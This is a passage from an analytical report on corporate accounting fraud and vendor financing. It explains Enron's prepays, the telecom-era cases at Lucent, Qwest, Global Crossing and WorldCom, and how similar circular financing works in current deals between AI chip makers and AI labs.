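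The last one closed on September 28, 2001, the same day Enron closed the Raptors. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Case History* (2002), it had three steps:

1. Chase paid $350 million to Mahonia, a company on the island of Jersey. Mahonia promised to pay Chase whatever a fixed quantity of gas was worth on March 26, 2002.
2. Mahonia paid the $350 million to Enron, and Enron made Mahonia the same promise.
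3. Enron promised to pay Chase a fixed $355.9 million on March 26, and Chase promised to pay Enron the market value of the gas.

Whatever the gas turned out to be worth, that sum would pass from Enron to Mahonia to Chase and back to Enron. Only Enron's fixed payment remained, so Enron had borrowed $350 million for six months at about 3.4 percent a year. Mahonia had no employees, and Chase's lawyers reviewed its contracts for it.

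In *The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse*, Roach (2002), the Senate subcommittee's chief investigator, testified that Enron raised more than $8 billion through prepays over about six years, mostly from Chase and Citigroup. To count as trading, a prepay needed three independent parties, trades that were not linked, someone who bore the price risk, and a real business reason. Roach found that Enron's deals failed all four tests. Enron even treated them as loans on its tax returns so that it could deduct the interest.

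The bankers knew that Enron wanted these deals to hide debt. *Enron aided by Citigroup and JP Morgan?*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, quotes a 1998 JP Morgan email about Enron: "they are able to hide funded debt from their equity analysts".

### How much the accounts were wrong

The bankruptcy examiner identified another source of false profit. Enron moved assets such as its headquarters into partnerships that were supposed to produce tax deductions years later, and immediately reported the expected savings as profit. The headquarters deal raised reported profit by $229 million while causing Enron to pay about $131 million in extra tax. According to Cook, all the tax deals together added $886.5 million to reported profit.

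| Device | Effect on reported profit | Effect on reported debt |
|---|---|---|
| Booking future income early | $65 million from Cuiaba and $25.7 million from JEDI's fee, among other cases | None directly |
| Chewco and JEDI | $396 million too high after tax, 1997 to 2000 | $561 million to $711 million too low each year |
| Rhythms hedge | $103 million too high after tax, 1999 and 2000 | None |
| Raptors | Almost $1.1 billion too high before tax, July 2000 to September 2001 | None directly |
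| Prepays | Little | About $4 billion too low at the end of 2000 |
| Tax deals | $886.5 million too high after tax, through September 2001 | None |

The rows should not be added up, since some figures are before tax and others after. The prepays did the most to hide debt. Roach calculated that they let Enron report $10 billion of debt for 2000 instead of about $14 billion, and $3.2 billion of cash from operations instead of about $1.7 billion. Enron's November restatement reduced profit by $586 million, or about 20 percent, over nearly four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. It did not correct the prepays or reverse the Raptors' profits for 2000, so investors still had accounts that were badly wrong.

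### The collapse and the convictions

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief executive, resigned on August 14, 2001, and the chairman, Kenneth Lay, took the job back. On October 16 Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge, mostly for closing the Raptors, and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Most of the cut corrected a basic error in which Enron had counted as assets the IOUs it received from the Raptors in return for stock.

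Fastow went on leave on October 24, and the restatement followed two weeks later. The next day a rival, Dynegy, agreed to buy Enron in a deal that Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* valued at $7.8 billion. But some of the SPVs' lenders could demand repayment if Enron's credit rating and share price fell far enough. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Accounting Treatment of Prepays; Effect of Enron's Financial Statement* (2002) puts that debt at $3.9 billion. On November 28 the rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk and Dynegy withdrew. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

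| Person | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kopper, finance executive | Pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering | 3 years and 1 month |
| Ben Glisan, treasurer | Pleaded guilty in 2003 to conspiracy to commit wire and securities fraud | 5 years |
| Andrew Fastow, chief financial officer | Pleaded guilty in 2004 to two conspiracy counts involving wire and securities fraud | 6 years |
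| Richard Causey, chief accounting officer | Pleaded guilty in 2005 to securities fraud | 5½ years |
| Jeffrey Skilling, chief executive | Found guilty by a jury in 2006 of conspiracy, securities fraud, insider trading and lying to auditors | More than 24 years, later cut to 14 |
| Kenneth Lay, chairman | Found guilty in 2006 of conspiracy and several kinds of fraud | Died before sentencing, and the court erased the convictions |

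Glisan's plea concerned the first Raptor. At the trial of Skilling and Lay, prosecutors focused on what the two had told investors about Enron's health, which was easier to explain to a jury than the accounting. The SEC also brought a civil case against Lay, Skilling and Causey. In 2003 JPMorgan Chase paid $135 million and Citigroup $120 million to settle SEC charges over their prepays, without admitting wrongdoing. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

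### What was legal, what was not and what was hidden

Much of this was legal. A company could guarantee an SPV's loans and still keep it off the balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3 percent of its capital. Mark-to-market accounting was allowed for gas contracts. Enron's board approved Fastow's role as manager of the LJM partnerships, and Enron mentioned them in its filings, so the popular story that the partnerships were secret is partly wrong.

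Chewco and the Rhythms hedge clearly broke the consolidation rules, and Andersen eventually agreed. The Raptors are a less clear case because Andersen approved them step by step, but Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron's accounting for them was probably wrong on several grounds. Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, went further, concluding that Enron manipulated its statements in violation of GAAP and that a court could find that Fastow, Causey and other officers knew the results were materially misleading.

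The concealment matters most, because an accounting error alone is not fraud. The Raptors' shortfall of about $500 million never reached the full board. Rating agencies did not know the extent of the prepays. Enron reported selling assets to the LJM partnerships but not that it had bought some of them back within months. Four features made this fraud, and they are the ones to look for in AI companies' deals:

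- **No independent outside investor.** The money that was supposed to bear the risk came from Enron itself, from a lender holding Enron-supplied cash, or from a fund that had already been repaid.
- **Hidden side agreements.** LJM2's $41 million condition appeared in no Raptor contract. There is also some evidence that Enron privately promised to protect the LJM partnerships from losses on three asset purchases.
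- **Executives profiting on both sides.** Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships while he was Enron's finance chief. Kopper and his partner put $125,000 into Chewco and received more than $10 million.
- **False public statements.** Enron told shareholders that its terms with the partnerships were reasonable compared with deals between strangers. Investigators could not find that anyone had checked.

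### How the rules changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Chief executives and finance chiefs must now personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and an executive who willfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison. Managers must assess their company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must test them. The law also created a regulator for auditors and barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Andersen had charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM deals, on top of its audit fees.

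The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes GAAP, replaced the 3 percent test in 2003. Its new rule applied to variable interest entities, broadly those whose outside owners have too little money at risk or too little control. A company had to consolidate such an entity if it stood to bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains, however few votes it held. The rule presumed that outside equity below 10 percent was too little unless the company could show otherwise. Enron had guaranteed most of Chewco's debt, so it would have had great difficulty keeping Chewco off its books under this rule, even if the missing $6.6 million had been real. The board changed the test again in 2009, after banks had kept mortgage vehicles off their balance sheets. Companies now first determine who controls the activities that most affect the entity's results.

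Another rule, from late 2002, made companies record a liability for the fair value of most new guarantees and disclose the most they might have to pay. Sarbanes-Oxley also required the SEC to mandate more disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements. From 2003 companies had to describe these arrangements in a separate, labeled section of their annual reports, and most also had to include a table of future contractual payments. The SEC dropped both requirements in 2020. Companies must still discuss material arrangements and commitments, but they can spread the discussion through the report.

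## How the dot-com and telecom boom was financed

Enron went bankrupt just as the telecom industry was running out of money. In the late 1990s, internet companies raised most of their money by selling shares. Telecom companies had to build networks before they could serve customers, so they borrowed heavily from banks, bond investors and their own suppliers. The Nasdaq share index, which included many companies of both kinds, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002.

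Much of the overbuilding involved no deception. A 1996 law opened local telephone service to competition, and new carriers rushed to build networks. Several companies laid fiber-optic cable along similar routes, while engineers kept finding ways to send more data through each strand. By 1999, a strand in the network of Qwest, a Denver carrier, could carry 256 times as much data as when Qwest installed it, according to the SEC's complaint against the company. Each company's plan could look sensible alone, but together the companies built far more capacity than customers would pay for, and prices collapsed. Tunguz (2025), an investor who compares the period with today's AI spending, counts 47 new local carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

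None of that required a lie. Some companies did lie, usually after they had promised investors growth that the market no longer supplied.

### Lucent's loans to its customers

Lucent Technologies, which AT&T spun off in 1996, made switches and other network equipment. Large phone companies could pay for this equipment out of their profits, but the new carriers could not, so Lucent lent them money or guaranteed their loans. This practice is called vendor financing. Lucent is the precedent that critics of Nvidia's investments in its customers cite most often.

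Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $100, and the carrier uses it to buy a switch that cost the supplier $60 to make. The supplier reports $100 of revenue and $40 of profit, but it is out $60 in cash and is owed $100 by the carrier. If the carrier fails and repays nothing, the supplier writes off the $100 and ends up with a $60 loss overall. The sale was real, because the carrier received a switch. But GAAP lets the supplier record the revenue immediately only if it can be reasonably sure of payment, so the reported profit depends on its judgment of whether the carrier will pay.

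Lucent judged its customers' credit poorly. Martina Hund-Mejean, who took over its treasury, found that the finance staff had little influence over the sales team, Treasury & Risk (2002) reported. Managers ignored credit warnings and lent customers money to close deals, because Wall Street expected sales to keep growing by 10 percent or more a year. Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000.

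The annual report of Lucent Technologies (2002) gives the following figures, for financial years that end in September.

| Year | Revenue | Loans and guarantees promised to customers, at year-end | Charge for expected losses on customers' debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $28.9 billion | $8.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2001 | $21.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2002 | $12.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

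Customers never used most of the $8.1 billion. By September 2001 they had drawn $3.0 billion, of which Lucent expected to lose $2.1 billion. The bad loans were a small part of Lucent's losses. It lost about $27 billion before tax in 2001 and 2002, and charges for customers' debts, including ordinary unpaid bills, made up about 13 percent of that. Restructuring costs and write-downs of assets, including companies it had bought during the boom, came to $12.4 billion. Lucent blamed its fall in revenue mainly on spending cuts by large phone companies, but acknowledged that lending more selectively had also reduced sales.

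Other suppliers also financed their customers, on a smaller scale. According to Tunguz, the Canadian company Nortel extended $3.1 billion of customer financing, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and Cisco promised $2.4 billion.

### What happened at Winstar

Lucent's best-documented borrower was Winstar, which was building a broadband network. In October 1998 Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line for equipment and services, with nearly all of Winstar's assets as collateral. Winstar had to buy at least 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that, or pay surcharges. In May 2000 Winstar raised money from banks and other investors and repaid the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent, so other lenders took over the risk. Lucent then opened a second line, from which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time.

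Lucent's relationship with Winstar soon deteriorated. *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), a federal appeals court opinion, summarizes what the bankruptcy judge found after a 21-day trial. Lucent made Winstar buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, and in many cases Winstar never needed it. Some of the goods Winstar paid for stayed in Lucent's buildings. When Winstar resisted, Lucent threatened to stop lending. Lucent also delayed a formal notice that would have alerted the public to Winstar's financial trouble, so that it could make more sales first.

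In December 2000 Winstar borrowed $200 million from Siemens, a rival of Lucent, Winstar's supplier and lender. Winstar asked to keep at least half of the money, but Lucent threatened to cut off its credit and took $188.2 million as repayment. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Tunguz reports that Lucent had refused it a final $90 million and later wrote off $700 million.

A lender must normally return payments it received in the 90 days before a borrower's bankruptcy, but an insider must return payments from the full year before. The bankruptcy judge ruled that Lucent had controlled Winstar so closely that it counted as an insider. CFO magazine reported that the judgment came to $244 million. The appeals court upheld the order to return the $188.2 million.

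The judge found that "Lucent used Winstar to inflate Lucent's own revenues", but did not decide whether Lucent had defrauded its own shareholders, because the case concerned how to divide what was left of Winstar. A supplier that lends to its customer can also decide what the customer buys, and the supplier's accounts don't show which sales the customer wanted.

### What the SEC charged Lucent with

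SEC (2004) charged Lucent and ten people over revenue that the company should not have recorded, or should have recorded later, but did not object to the lending. The SEC alleged that this revenue came to $1.148 billion in the 2000 financial year and raised pre-tax profit by 16 percent. Sales staff had made promises to customers and hidden them from Lucent's accountants.

Most of the disputed revenue came from distributors, which buy equipment to resell. According to the amended complaint in SEC (2005), the distributor Anixter hesitated in September 2000 to take another $110 million of equipment. Nina Aversano, Lucent's head of North American sales, allegedly promised that Lucent would take back whatever Anixter could not sell, refused to put the promise in writing, and then told Lucent's chief accountant that there was no agreement beyond the signed letter. GAAP does not allow a seller to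 record a sale as final if the buyer can freely reverse it. In December 2000, Lucent agreed to take back $352 million of equipment from Anixter and another distributor, Graybar.

In September 2000 Winstar agreed to pay $135 million for a package of Lucent software that Winstar's negotiator, David Ackerman, thought was worth about $25 million. In return Lucent promised a $35 million credit, a $45 million credit toward a laboratory, and lower prices on equipment. Lucent's sales staff put these in three letters with false October dates, so that the promises would seem unconnected to the September sale. Lucent recorded $125 million from the sale, all of it as profit, which made up 26 percent of its pre-tax profit for the quarter.

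The bankruptcy judge found that Lucent bullied Winstar, while the SEC alleged that Ackerman knew how badly Lucent needed revenue before its year-end and used that to get better terms. Both could be right, since Lucent controlled Winstar's credit but needed Winstar's help to meet its own revenue target.

Lucent paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the SEC's investigation, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The last two sales executives settled in June 2010 (SEC 2010). In a similar case, Nortel paid $35 million in 2007 to settle SEC charges that it had recorded revenue too early and manipulated its reserves. The charges were not based on its loans to customers. A Canadian judge acquitted three former Nortel executives of fraud in 2013.

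### Capacity swaps

Qwest and Global Crossing owned long-distance fiber networks. They sold other carriers the right to use a set amount of capacity for 20 years or more, and bought such rights themselves. Doing both can make sense, because buying capacity on a rival's cable can be cheaper than laying another one. But by early 2001 both companies could often find buyers only by agreeing to buy a similar amount of capacity in return.

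Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years and pay on the same day, so neither ends up with more cash. Each spent $40 million building the capacity it sold. The result each reports for the first year depends on the accounting method.

| Each carrier's first year | Record the whole sale at once | Spread the sale over 20 years | Treat it as an exchange of similar assets |
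|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Cost of the capacity it gave up | $40 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Cost of the capacity it received | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Profit or loss | $55 million profit | $2 million loss | $2 million loss |
| Net cash | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, no sale has taken place, so the new capacity takes on the $40 million cost of the old, which the carrier spreads over 20 years. All three methods produce the same $40 million loss over the full period, before counting any earnings from the new capacity. Recording the sale at once brings profit forward, but charges of $5 million a year then reverse it, so the company, like Enron with its gas contracts, needs ever bigger deals to keep growing.

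Qwest recorded the sales at once. Its managers also asked investors to judge it by profit before depreciation and similar charges, which never includes the cost of the capacity it received. The SEC alleged that Qwest fraudulently recorded $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and early 2002, including revenue from equipment sales and from capacity sales that were not part of swaps. Staff called these one-time deals the company's "heroin". Qwest reported revenue growth of 12 percent for the second quarter of 2001, but without the deals it would have been 6 percent. It signed $495 million of capacity sales in the last three days of that quarter, and its revenue exactly matched Wall Street's forecast. Accounting staff twice drafted a disclosure of the capacity sales, and senior managers rejected both drafts.

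A seller could record a sale immediately only if the buyer got specific capacity and could not swap it for another route later. Many buyers wanted to be able to swap, so Qwest's salespeople secretly promised that they could. In December 2000 Cable & Wireless, a British carrier, bought $109 million of capacity it did not want after an email from the account of Qwest's president guaranteed an exchange. A congressman said at a hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002), that the president denied knowing about the message.

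In October 2004, the SEC announced a $250 million penalty, which Qwest paid without admitting the charges (SEC, 2004). In March 2005, the SEC sued Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, and eight other people for fraud (SEC, 2005). In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading in 2007.

**Global Crossing** did the same kind of deals but spread the revenue over the life of each contract in its official accounts. It also published an unofficial figure, "Cash Revenue", which counted the money at once, and analysts based their forecasts on such figures. The SEC's *In the Matter of Global Crossing Ltd* (2005) found that swaps made up 66 percent of capacity sales in the first quarter of 2001 and 91 percent in the second. Without the swaps, the company's preferred profit measure for the second quarter would have been a loss of $43 million instead of a profit of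 $472 million.

Global Crossing told investors that it had bought capacity from its own customers, and it gave the amounts. It did not explain that many sales depended on those purchases or that it probably could not keep making sales this way. The SEC therefore found a reporting violation. The company's former chief executive and two finance executives paid $100,000 each without admitting the allegations, and nobody at the company faced fraud charges, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The SEC's commissioners also rejected a staff recommendation to charge the founder, Gary Winnick, the paper reported in *SEC Won't Charge, Fine Global Crossing Founder*. Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade* reported that Global Crossing maintained that its swaps were lawful and fully disclosed.

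The two companies also swapped capacity with each other. In September 2001 Qwest sold Global Crossing $63.4 million of capacity in North America and bought $67.2 million in South America. Qwest paid $3.8 million more than it received, but recorded about $29 million of revenue immediately. To make the deal look complete before the quarter ended, the companies faxed each other copies of checks, but the money moved on October 1.

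### Round-trip advertising at Homestore and AOL

Internet companies could create revenue by sending their own money through other companies. Homestore ran websites that listed homes for sale, and investors watched its advertising revenue closely. In 2001 it paid several suppliers inflated prices for products and services. The suppliers used the money to buy advertising from media companies, including AOL, the largest internet provider in the United States. The media companies then bought advertising from Homestore.

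If Homestore paid a supplier $10 and the media company kept $1, Homestore got $9 back and recorded it as advertising revenue, even though it had $1 less cash than before. The SEC alleged that Homestore added about $46 million to its revenue in this way. The SEC did not charge the company, because it had cooperated quickly, but charged three executives, who pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The chief executive, Stuart Wolff, also pleaded guilty after an appeals court threw out his earlier conviction and ordered a new trial.

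AOL was a go-between for Homestore and also did its own round-trip deals. According to the SEC, AOL gave other companies money to buy advertising that they would not otherwise have bought, for example by overpaying them for something else. Its parent, Time Warner, agreed in 2005 to pay $300 million without admitting the charges, and to remove about $500 million of advertising revenue from its past accounts. It had already agreed to pay $210 million to resolve a criminal investigation.

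### WorldCom's running costs

WorldCom, a large long-distance phone company, paid other carriers to complete its customers' calls. These line costs were running costs, so WorldCom should have subtracted them from revenue as they arose. From 2001 its finance staff instead recorded some of them as assets, as if the company had bought equipment.

If a company pays $100 in line costs and correctly records them as an expense, its profit falls by $100 that year. If it records them as an asset with a 20-year life, its profit falls by only $5. The false entry also moves the $100 from operating cash flow to investment, so the company's operations seem to bring in more cash than they do. WorldCom's false entries raised both profit and operating cash flow, so comparing the two would not have exposed the fraud. Free cash flow, which also subtracts investment, would not have changed.

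WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had wrongly treated about $3.9 billion of expenses in this way. Investigators later found more than $9 billion of false entries, including many that used up reserves to reduce reported costs. Its bankruptcy that July was the largest in the US up to then. A jury convicted the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, of fraud, and he was sentenced to 25 years. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, pleaded guilty and received five years. WorldCom settled with the SEC for $750 million.

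### Which cases were fraud

Lucent's customer loans and its false sales belong in different categories, even though both raised the same revenue line.

| Conduct | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent's loans to customers | Disclosed and risky, with aggressive judgments about who would repay | Customers received real equipment, but managers ignored warnings about their credit |
| Lucent's sales with side agreements | Strong evidence of fraud, but the company settled | Sales staff hid promises and put false dates on letters |
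| Qwest's swaps | Strong evidence of fraud, but the company settled | Staff hid promises and backdated contracts |
| Global Crossing's swaps | Misleading without proven intent | The official accounts spread the revenue, but investors did not learn how far sales depended on purchases |
| AOL's advertising deals | Alleged fraud, settled | AOL paid for some of its own revenue |
| Homestore's advertising deals | Fraud | Executives pleaded guilty |
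| WorldCom's line costs | Fraud | A jury convicted the chief executive, and the finance chief pleaded guilty |

### How much of the loss came from misreporting

The SEC's cases and the companies' accounts provide no good estimate of how much of the loss came from failed demand and how much from misreporting. Rough comparisons based on them suggest that failed demand caused more of it.

Lucent's annual revenue fell by $16.6 billion between 2000 and 2002. The company had already removed $679 million of improper revenue from the 2000 figure. Most of the SEC's remaining allegations concerned $511 million that Lucent had recorded too early. Even if the 2000 figure still included all $511 million, that would explain only about 3 percent of the fall. Shareholders lost more from the misreporting than that suggests, since Lucent's stock dropped about 16 percent when the company first announced a revenue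 problem in November 2000 and about 13 percent after a second announcement in December.

WorldCom's shares traded above $60 in 1999 and were below $1 when it admitted the false entries. Nearly all of the fall therefore came before investors knew about the fraud, although some had begun to suspect it after the SEC opened an inquiry in March 2002. James Greenwood, who chaired the House subcommittee that held the hearing, put the losses of Global Crossing's shareholders at $54 billion, while the Los Angeles Business Journal put them at about $40 billion. Global Crossing's swaps in the first half of 2001 came to $891 million and added almost nothing to its official profit.

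Misreporting probably mattered most at Qwest, whose market value fell from $91 billion to $1.9 billion. One-time sales had supplied about half of its reported growth in mid-2001. But its competitors were also struggling with falling prices, so correct accounts would not have prevented most of that loss.

Falling demand also gave managers a reason to lie, and the lies led companies to waste more money. Qwest used its overpriced shares to buy US West, a regional phone company several times its size by revenue. Qwest later concluded that it could neither use nor resell two-thirds of the international capacity it had bought in swaps. Global Crossing could not afford to connect roughly $1 billion of capacity it had bought, and tried to sell it for a small fraction of the price.

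## Suppliers that fund their own customers

Lucent lent money to the carriers that bought its switches. AI suppliers more often buy shares in their customers, promise to buy services from them or guarantee their rent. These are all forms of vendor financing, an old and usually harmless practice. Car makers do it when they lend customers the money to buy their cars.

A car maker's loan to a buyer is also a circular deal, since the company immediately gets its money back as a sale and then waits years for the repayments. Calling a deal circular therefore describes where the money went and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Round-tripping, as in Homestore's advertising deals, is a circular deal with no real business purpose.

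The bank records would look much the same in all these cases. Three questions separate them:

1. Does the customer receive real goods and use them?
2. Can the customer pay, even if the supplier stops providing money?
3. Does money from outside the loop finally cover the cost?

Supplier financing raises little concern when the customer uses the goods and can pay for them with outside money, as when a driver borrows from a car maker and repays the loan from a salary paid by an unrelated employer. If nobody wants or uses the goods, the deal is round-tripping, and reporting it as ordinary revenue misleads investors. If the customer uses the goods but cannot pay without the supplier's help, the sale is real but the supplier bears the risk of not being paid, as Lucent did with its weaker telecom carriers. If outside money never arrives, investors will lose even if all the companies involved were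 honest.

For AI, the outside money that counts is what subscribers and businesses pay to use the models. New shareholders also bring in money from outside the loop, but this only postpones the third question, because they expect to get back more than they put in.

### Investing $10 and selling $10 of chips

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $10 on chips that cost $2.50 to make. (Nvidia's costs were about a quarter of its revenue in mid-2026.) The chip maker reports $10 of revenue and $7.50 of profit. Its $10 has come back, so it has in effect swapped chips that cost it $2.50 to make for shares that it values at $10. Whether that was a good trade depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

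| | The shares keep their value | The lab fails | The shares were worth only $4 from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 | $10 | $4 |
| Cost of the chips | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Profit on the sale | $7.50 | $7.50 | $1.50 |
| Later loss on the shares | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Overall result | $7.50 profit | $2.50 loss | $1.50 profit |
| Change in cash, before selling any shares | –$2.50 | –$2.50 | –$2.50 |

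If the lab fails, the chip maker reports the $10 as an investment loss, on a different line from revenue, so the sales growth it has already reported does not change.

Neither operating cash flow nor free cash flow includes the $10 the chip maker paid for the lab's shares. The $10 it received from the lab counts as operating cash, while the share purchase counts as investment. Operating cash flow is therefore $7.50, the same as profit, so comparing the two doesn't reveal a problem. Free cash flow is also $7.50, because it subtracts only capital expenditure. An analyst has to subtract the share purchase too to see that the chip maker has $2.50 less in the bank.

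The adjustment roughly halves Nvidia's free cash flow. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $74.4 billion of operating cash flow and $4.4 billion of spending on property, equipment and intangible assets, which leaves free cash flow of about $70 billion. It also bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies and sold $7.2 billion, which reduces the figure to about $35 billion. Not all of the shares were in customers, so the adjustment overstates the effect of circular deals, but it shows how much of its cash Nvidia invested in other companies.

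### What the revenue rules require

Three parts of GAAP's revenue rules matter most here.

A contract must have **commercial substance**, meaning that the seller expects it to change the risk, timing or amount of its future cash flows. If the chip maker and the lab sent each other $10 and no chips moved, the contract would change none of these, so the chip maker could not report revenue. The $10 chip deal passes because the chip maker gives up chips and takes on the risk that the lab will fail. Almost any deal involving real goods passes this test, so it mainly rules out round trips in which only money changes hands.

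**Collection** must be probable. The seller has to judge whether the customer is able and willing to pay substantially all of the price. Lucent had to make this judgment about every carrier it lent to, and made it badly. A supplier that buys shares in its customer passes this test much more easily, because the customer then has cash and pays promptly. The customer can still fail, but the supplier's loss would then be on its shares rather than on unpaid bills, which analysts watch closely.

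The third rule covers **payments to a customer**. The seller must deduct these payments from revenue unless it gets something distinct in return, and even then it must deduct any amount it pays above fair value. If the lab's shares were worth $4 and the chip maker paid $10, the extra $6 was a discount on the chips, and revenue is $4. The seller must also consider contracts together if it negotiated them as a package, so it cannot avoid the rule by putting the share purchase and the chip order in separate contracts.

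This rule is the main safeguard against circular revenue, and it depends on knowing what the shares are worth. For a private lab, the usual evidence is the price other investors paid in the same funding round, which is reliable only if those investors have nothing to sell to the lab. If the valuation is too high, the supplier overstates both the value of its stake and its revenue.

The rule is even weaker when other companies stand between the supplier and the company it funds. It covers payments to a customer's customers when they are buying the supplier's goods. But the labs mostly rent computing from cloud companies, which buy the chips, often through server manufacturers. Money from Nvidia to a lab may pass through two or three companies before it returns to Nvidia, and accountants can reasonably disagree about whether renting a cloud company's computers counts as buying Nvidia's goods.

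These rules don't require a company to show that outside money will eventually cover the cost, so it can report every circular deal correctly and still be selling to customers who will never earn enough to cover it.

### The main deals

The best-known deals differ a great deal in what the supplier gives and what it gets.

| Supplier | Customer | What the supplier provides | What the customer buys |
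|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About $30 billion for shares, after announcing up to $100 billion | Computing on Nvidia systems, with a target of at least 10 gigawatts |
| AMD | OpenAI | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each | Up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by late 2024, then $5 billion in 2026 and up to $20 billion later | More than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud technology over ten years |
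| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft computing, running on Nvidia systems |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Money for shares, and a promise to buy computing that CoreWeave cannot sell | Nvidia chips |

**Nvidia and OpenAI** signed a letter of intent in September 2025. Nvidia said the partnership would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems, measured by the electricity they use. It was to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that Nvidia makes about $35 billion in sales per gigawatt of data center. On that estimate, 10 gigawatts would have brought in about $350 billion. Nvidia's investment would have covered less than a third of that, leaving OpenAI and its partners to find the rest.

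The letter did not bind either company. In February 2026 Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round, alongside Amazon and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Totals of circular deals that still include the $100 billion count money that Nvidia never paid. A neutral price for OpenAI is hard to find even in this round, because Amazon, the largest investor, also sells it computing. Nvidia has since guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data center rent.

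In October 2025 **AMD**, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price. That is about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the shares in portions as it deploys AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price all the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell some to help pay for the chips.

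OpenAI gives AMD nothing for the warrant except its orders, so the rule on payments to customers applies, and AMD must deduct the warrant's value from its revenue as it makes the sales. But GAAP generally fixes that value on the day of the grant. If AMD sells $100 of chips and grants a warrant worth $10 that day, it reports $90 of revenue. If the shares later triple, AMD's other shareholders have given away roughly $30 but reported revenue is still $90, so the accounts understate the cost of the sale even though they follow the rules.

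**Anthropic** has taken money from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and buys computing from all of them directly or indirectly. The deal with Microsoft and Nvidia is the most circular. Nvidia announced its investment alongside Anthropic's expansion on Nvidia systems in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia's money can go to Anthropic, then to Microsoft as rent, and back to Nvidia when Microsoft buys chips. Together the two suppliers promised to invest at most half of what Anthropic agreed to spend with Microsoft. Amazon's past and promised investments come to about a third of what Anthropic committed to spend with it over ten years. Anthropic has to get most of the money for these purchases from customers or other investors, so the sales depend much less on the supplier's money than the sale in the $10 example does.

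Nvidia sells to CoreWeave, buys from it and owns shares in it. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed in an SEC filing that, through April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave's other customers do not take. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion.

Suppose CoreWeave can rent out a data center for $100 a year but finds customers for only $70 of it. Nvidia has promised to pay for the remaining $30. That promise reassures CoreWeave's lenders, which helps CoreWeave buy more chips. Nvidia records the chip sales at once, but the cost of the promise appears only if capacity goes unsold. That is most likely in a slump, when Nvidia's own chip sales would also be falling.

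Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave resembles Lucent's promise to take back whatever Anixter could not sell, but Lucent allegedly hid its promise from its accountants, while CoreWeave published Nvidia's. CoreWeave also keeps the chips, so Nvidia would be buying a service rather than reversing a sale. If Nvidia paid more than the market price for the capacity, it would have to deduct the excess from its revenue.

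Nvidia has since made more promises of this kind, and by July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to what it calls AI cloud agreements. The cloud companies buy Nvidia's products, and Nvidia agrees to rent capacity from them. They may sell that capacity to others at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes, and in some cases Nvidia receives a share of their revenue. Nvidia lists these agreements separately from another $29 billion of cloud contracts for its own research. The separation is useful because only the $36 billion resembles a promise to stand in for missing customers. The note describes the partners only as leading AI clouds, so it does not show how much of the total belongs to CoreWeave.

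### Nvidia's growing shareholdings

The value of Nvidia's stakes in other companies rose from about $40 billion at the end of January 2026 to about $99 billion at the end of July, or 31 percent of its total assets. The July total consisted of $48 billion in shares of public companies and $51 billion in private holdings. Most of the growth in private holdings came by late April, when Nvidia reported that they had reached $43 billion, up from $22 billion in January.

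Most of the increase was new money, though part of it came from rising prices. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in six months, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. It had agreed to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions, in AI model makers, companies that finance infrastructure and other private companies.

These totals include companies that do not buy many AI chips. For example, Nvidia had invested $5 billion in Intel, another chip maker. In the quarter to July, Nvidia also received warrants to buy shares in public companies. It valued them at $824 million and put off reporting most of the benefit. A company trying hard to inflate its profit would have looked for a way to report the whole benefit at once.

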